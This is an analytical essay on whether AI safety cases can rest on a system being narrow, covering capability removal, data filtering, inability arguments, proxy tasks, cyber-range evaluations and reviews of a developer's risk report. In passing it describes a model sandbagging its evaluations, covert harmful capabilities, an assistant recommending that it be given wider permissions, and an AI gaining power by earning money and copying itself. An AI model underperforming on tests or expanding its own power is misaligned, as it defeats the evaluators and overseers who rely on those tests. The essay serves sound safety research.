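This last step is sound if the agent learns when to hold back, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. A bank employee with keys to the vault can do everything that one without keys can, but the bank may still prefer not to hand them out. Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choices about which words in a sentence to concentrate on, which change nothing outside the computer. A translation service can make millions of such choices and still be narrow in permissions. His example of AlphaGo even suggests that a system can learn by acting and still have narrow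 competence. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself, but it could still only play Go. Searching the web or running experiments is different, because the system then affects the world while it learns.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool looking for the best plan should consider every resource its user has, and that one of the most useful is the tool itself. If the lead asks how to keep the server clear, the assistant might sensibly recommend that she give it permanent control of the disk. The recommendation can be honest, and she can refuse it, but if she usually follows the assistant's advice, she may widen its permissions herself.

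### Training a model to know less

If permissions tend to grow, narrow competence protects better than narrow permissions, because nobody can switch on an ability that a model doesn't have. Developers could build such a model by training a narrow one from scratch or by removing abilities from a general one.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested both. Its artificial task used strings of ones and zeros, and a network had to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four simple skills each covered four positions, and a composite skill covered all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five skills, 27 learned the composite one within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite skill alone did, although every example they saw concerned that skill.

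The likely explanation is that a network trained on everything works out the four simple answers first and then combines them, so it handles four values instead of 16. Inferring intent could work in a similar way, by combining skills that concern disks, contracts and people's habits into a judgement about what the team lead would accept. If so, a network trained only on examples of such judgements might never learn to make them. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that developers can train driverless cars without a broad collection of text.

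Removing abilities from a general network was also difficult. In networks with two composite skills, the researchers tried to keep only one by deleting the neurons that mattered least to it. A little further training often restored some of the unwanted skill too, because the same neurons contributed to both. Deleting neurons worked better when the researchers first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero, and they could then no longer recover the unwanted skill.

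They then tried to turn Llama 3.2, a general language model with about a billion parameters, into a smaller model that predicts Python code. Deleting parts of it and retraining the rest took less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to copy a larger model's predictions. But deleting random parts eventually worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the researchers had not found a separate "Python" part to keep. They tested the smaller models only on Python, so it's unclear how much else those models could still do. Predicting code is also much easier than working out what a customer wants a program to do.

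At the end of the paper, Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is a large collection of specialised circuits, developers should be able to copy out the ones they need. If its intelligence comes from a single unified method, a narrow model may never be as strong as a general one. Even the first possibility may not help much with an assistant that takes open-ended instructions, since nobody can say in advance which circuits it will need.

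*Deep Ignorance* (2025) had a more modest aim, to remove only one hazardous subject. It filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. The models lacked the hazardous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it.

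These models have narrower knowledge but can still reason about a wide range of subjects, so they could presumably infer intent on most of them. Filtering also limits intent inference, however. A laboratory assistant with no knowledge of dangerous pathogens can't warn a researcher that a proposed experiment might create one. It could still recognise that the request concerns an area where its knowledge is limited, and refer the researcher to a specialist.

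### One model under two sets of restrictions

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos show how little a restriction may reveal about competence. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that version 5 of both, released in June 2026, shared a base model. Fable had cautious safeguards for general use, while a small group of partners got Mythos without the restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* relays the company's warning that people could misuse Fable's abilities if the safeguards were missing.

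The arrangement has continued. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, again share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

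If someone tests only Fable and it doesn't break into a computer network, the better conclusion is that its safeguards held against that tester, not that it lacks the ability. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, never had the dangerous knowledge. Fable is narrower than Mythos in what it is permitted to do, but both are broadly competent.

Applying the restriction depends partly on the user's intent. A company checking its own defences and a criminal planning an attack might type the same request, and if the words and files are identical, better interpretation can't tell them apart. Vetting customers provides evidence that the request doesn't contain.

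The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its developer places it on the market. Safeguards like Fable's don't make a model narrow under that definition.

Because breadth is hard to measure, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rough test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission says it included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

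The test allows exceptions in both directions. A large model that only transcribes speech generates text but can perform just a narrow set of tasks, so it doesn't count as general-purpose. A dedicated translation model would presumably be excluded for the same reason. A model that fails the rough test can still count if it is unusually general. The Commission thus treats the ability to produce language as evidence of generality, but the range of tasks a model can competently perform can override that evidence. An assistant that reliably carried out open-ended requests would be unlikely to qualify for the exception for narrow models, since those requests would require it to perform a wide range of tasks.

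## Safety cases that rest on a system being narrow

Whether the law counts a system as general-purpose doesn't settle whether it is safe. In several industries, developers have to argue separately that a system is safe, in a safety case. Under the definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they only have to argue that it is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Engineers begin the safety case when they start developing a system and revise it until they retire the system.

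*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim, such as "this system poses no unacceptable risk", is too vague to test, so developers break it down until they reach claims that evidence can support directly. They can split a claim into parts, which works only if the parts together cover the whole claim. They can also replace a claim about the real world with a claim about a test, which works only if the test is realistic enough. The safety case should state these assumptions, along with any "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim.

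### Where engineers have shown that a system works

Suppose a town wants a driverless shuttle that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. Nobody can show that the network will recognise every pedestrian everywhere, so the engineers declare an operating domain, such as four mapped streets in daylight and dry weather, at up to 30 kilometres an hour.

The declared domain lets the engineers make claims they can test. At 30 kilometres an hour, a shuttle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. The engineers can therefore claim that the network detects people on those streets from at least 20 metres away, and check this against recordings made there. One defeater would be that the recordings include hardly any wheelchair users. The engineers must also show that the shuttle detects when it is leaving its domain, for example because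 fog is coming down, and then stops safely.

The developer of an office assistant could also declare a domain, such as requests about a firm's own servers. A shuttle can check that it is within its domain by measuring its speed and how far it can see, but the assistant has no comparable way to tell when a request falls outside its own. The right way to handle an ordinary request to free up space may depend on an audit, a lawsuit or the date of the payroll.

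An operating domain also doesn't show what a system can't do. The shuttle's engineers argue that it won't drive in fog, not that it couldn't. That argument is enough for a shuttle, which can do little except drive. A developer who calls an assistant safe because it is "for server maintenance" has said what it is meant to do, but given no reason to think it couldn't help someone break into a hospital's network.

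### The inability argument

An inability argument is meant to supply that reason. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an argument that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with all its restrictions removed. The paper compares the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, nobody needs to guard the diamond. In other safety cases, the developer accepts that the system is capable and argues that it can be restrained or trusted, so the case is only as good as the restraints or the grounds for trust.

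Slightly condensed, their procedure for an inability argument is as follows:

1. Describe the system, the setting in which people will use it and the length of time the safety case covers.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, and the strategies by which the system or its users might bring them about.
3. For each strategy, find a "proxy task" that is safe to test, chosen so that a system that fails it could not carry out the strategy.
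4. Train the system on demonstrations of the proxy tasks, and show that it still fails them.
5. Show that this training would have revealed the ability if the system had it.
6. Show that the system will still lack the ability at the end of the period, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
7. Show that the testers are about as good at thinking of harmful strategies as the people or systems that might use them.

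For example, an AI system might gain power by earning money online and making copies of itself. One proxy task for this plan is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. If the system failed at that, it would be good evidence that the system could not carry out the larger plan.

Testers can't try every strategy or every way of improving a system's performance, so Clymer and colleagues want the system to fail even at much easier versions of the real task, to provide a margin of safety.

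Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), applied this outline to cyberattacks. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can test for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release and to withdraw the system if necessary. For conventional attacks, the developer combines types of attacker, method and target into specific scenarios. In one, someone with technical skills but no security expertise looks for flaws in the software behind essential services such as electricity.

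The proxy tasks for that scenario are "capture the flag" exercises, in which players search a vulnerable computer system for a hidden string of text. The AI passes the safety test if it can't raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers therefore need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the AI. They must also rule out the possibilities that they didn't try hard enough to bring out the AI's abilities and that it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

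The template saves work by letting developers concentrate on the easiest scenarios, on the assumption that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. This is risky because tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. The differences are small enough to be chance, and Sol solved none of the challenges in the top category, but its failures on easy challenges would still have been a poor guide to its performance on hard ones.

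### A short safety case for a server assistant

Imagine a developer that sells an assistant to small firms for looking after their servers. It takes requests in plain English, and the developer wants to show that for the next six months it couldn't help anyone break into a hospital's network. The case might run:

1. The assistant understands requests about servers, including limits that nobody stated, and asks when it can't tell. The developer tested this on 3,000 requests from real firms.
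2. It knows only about servers and ordinary office life.
3. It can't plan and carry out a long project outside server maintenance.
4. Breaking into a hospital's network takes such a project. The attacker has to find a flaw, write a program to exploit it and move through the network unnoticed.
5. Skilled testers trained the assistant on easier versions of these steps, and it still failed them.
6. A system that fails the easier versions would fail the real ones.
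7. Neither users nor updates will supply the missing abilities within six months.

So the assistant couldn't help anyone break into the hospital's network.

Whether these premises can all be true depends on what it takes to follow instructions reliably. The table applies the prerequisite claim to instruction following and compares it with the weaker version that the earlier arguments support.

| Premise | If reliable instruction following implied general capability | If it needs only broad knowledge |
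|---|---|---|
| Understands requests | Holds | Holds |
| Knows only servers and offices | Fails | Fails |
| Can't carry out long projects elsewhere | Fails | Can hold |
| A break-in takes a long project | Holds | Holds, but a person could run the project and use the assistant as an adviser |
| Failed the easier steps after training | Very likely fails | Can hold |
| Failing easier steps means failing real ones | Holds, but no longer helps | Can hold, with a wide enough margin |
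| Nobody will supply the missing abilities | No longer helps, since little is missing | In doubt, since a user could add a planning program |

If the prerequisite claim were true, the safety case would contradict itself, because the developer's claims about how well the assistant understands its users and how limited it is could not both be true. Testers who found no dangerous ability would most likely have tested badly.

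The weaker result does less damage to the safety case. The developer has to give up the premise that the system's knowledge is narrow, but the argument can still hold if the tests are good. The tests then have to support more of the conclusion, because an assistant that knows a great deal and lacks only the ability to plan is closer to being dangerous than one that also lacks the knowledge.

### When good understanding is bad news

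The developer can't leave out the evidence that the assistant understands its users, because customers want to see it and the safety case also relies on it to support the claim that the assistant won't delete the only copy of something. But the same evidence may make a reviewer less confident that the assistant is limited.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A reviewer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant is much more capable than the developer believes. The reviewer expects such an assistant to pass the test of understanding 90 percent of the time, and a limited one to pass 30 percent. When the assistant passes, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 10 percent to 25 percent. The assistant then fails the tests of attack skills, which a limited assistant would always fail and a highly capable one would fail 20 percent of the time because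 the testers hadn't brought out what it could do. That lowers the probability to about 6 percent. If the developer had run only the attack tests, it would have been about 2 percent.

If the prerequisite claim were true, a limited assistant could never pass the test of understanding. A reviewer would then be certain that any assistant that passed was highly capable, however many attack tests failed. The real figures are unknown because researchers haven't established why scores for instruction following and capability rise together across models.

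Poor understanding causes the opposite problem, since a system may fail a dangerous task only because it misread what the testers wanted. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. Such a failure is weak evidence of inability, because the model might succeed with clearer instructions. Testers should therefore check that a model understood a proxy task before counting its failure as evidence of safety.

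Some definitions of dangerous ability include working from a brief instruction. OpenAI considers a model's cybersecurity capability "Critical" if, for instance, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". The attacker's intent is usually obvious in such cases, so the model mostly has to fill in the method. But a customer who asks an assistant to "keep our servers healthy" also relies on it to turn a short instruction into a long series of sensible steps.

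### Four ways to repair the case

The developer could replace plain-English requests with a form. A form with five operations, 20 folders and 12 age limits allows 1,200 different requests, few enough for testers to try them all. This suits a job like clearing out old builds every night. For the team lead who wants space by Monday, it removes most of the assistant's value, because she has to work out which folders are safe to clear. The form also has to replace the general model, because a model behind a form is as capable as it was before.

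Alternatively, the assistant could accept any request but have a fixed set of actions, such as listing, archiving and restoring files. It could then no longer destroy the client's footage, but it also couldn't order a disk, mend a broken backup script or write to a supplier. Ten actions allow 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, which is too many to test, so engineers would have to show that the actions are harmless in any order. That is impossible if one of them is "run this script". The assistant could still tell a user how to attack a network. To prevent that, the developer would have to restrict its replies to a fixed list too, and then the assistant couldn't ask the lead a question that nobody had written in advance. Like a form placed in front of a general model, these restrictions narrow only the assistant's permissions.

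*Deep Ignorance* showed with filtered models that removing specific knowledge does change a model's competence. A server assistant would work almost as well without any knowledge of dangerous pathogens. However, in October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of protein models was effective and selective but might not withstand further training. An inability argument requires the system to remain incapable even after such training, so developers can't rely on filtering alone if others can retrain their model.

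Removing knowledge of cyberattacks would reduce an assistant's usefulness much more. An assistant that looks after servers has to know how intruders get in, or it might delete the logs that would reveal one. Attack knowledge may also be impossible to separate from general skills. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI considers attack skills increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy, the same improvements that make a coding assistant worth buying.

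The remaining option is to drop the claim that the assistant is narrow and test directly for each dangerous ability. This does not make the assistant less useful as long as it fails the tests. Of the four repairs, only this one keeps plain-language requests and a free choice of actions without depending on what the assistant knows. But if the assistant passes a test, the developer has to withhold the assistant or find a different argument for its safety.

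The tests are expensive and slow. If a system fails a task in all ten attempts, testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 26 percent, and an attacker may be able to try hundreds of times. The amount of computation allowed per attempt also matters, since AISI found that models achieve more when testers raise the limit.

A complete list of dangerous abilities is harder to get than a budget. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about whether the list is complete is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind, partly because AI systems are so open-ended. The list is longer for an assistant with broad knowledge. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also commission a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military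 aircraft. The inquiry proposed risk cases so that reviewers would look for possible failures. Outside experts have no reason to leave out an awkward scenario, but they too may fail to think of it.

### How inability claims have aged

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of the time seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes anywhere they might plausibly end up. They didn't expect this to last, because they thought systems that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on any reasonable list. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly predicted that inability arguments would support early safety cases but were unlikely to be the main focus of later ones.

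By 2026, evaluators were having trouble finding tasks hard enough to show inability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March was at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR could not use its 38 tasks to put any upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but this conclusion also relied on past trends and on information from Anthropic. A developer in that position can no longer support every claim of inability with a failed proxy task.

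Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a claim of this kind in its argument about misalignment. The first of the argument's eight numbered claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

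The following month, Cotra (2026) complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. Anthropic's report is clearly structured, but it describes some harms as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and it is hard to say what evidence would refute that.

In October, METR reviewed the same part of the report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly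 brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If the review is right, the low rating may not hold for a more capable model, even if the safeguards and training are no worse.

In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came nearly four months after the date the assessment covered.

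Cyberattacks are the clearest example of how quickly a safety case's premise can become false. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. If a model could handle only tasks a quarter as long as the shortest dangerous one, two doublings would eliminate that margin. This would take 16 months at the older rate and just over nine at the newer one.

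In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, so a test of only three attempts could easily have missed Mythos Preview's ability.

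AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168 and a median length of 15.4 hours. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a ten-million-token limit would have stopped it less than a seventh of the way through.

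The result doesn't show that either model could break into a typical company. As Zorz explains, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most firms' networks. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards, so the result doesn't describe the publicly available versions.

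An inability argument, however, concerns what a model can do without safeguards, so switching them off is correct. The other caveats are reasons to doubt that success on Zero Energy means success against a real company, but an inability argument needs a test that the model failed, and they don't provide one. Some harder tests still provide one. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges on FrontierCyber, more than twice Sol's share, but neither model solved any in the top category.

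Sol's failures on Zero Energy are still evidence about Sol, but they would not support a safety case for a server assistant whose developer had replaced Sol with GPT-6 Astra, even if the assistant kept its name, customers and description as a server maintenance tool.
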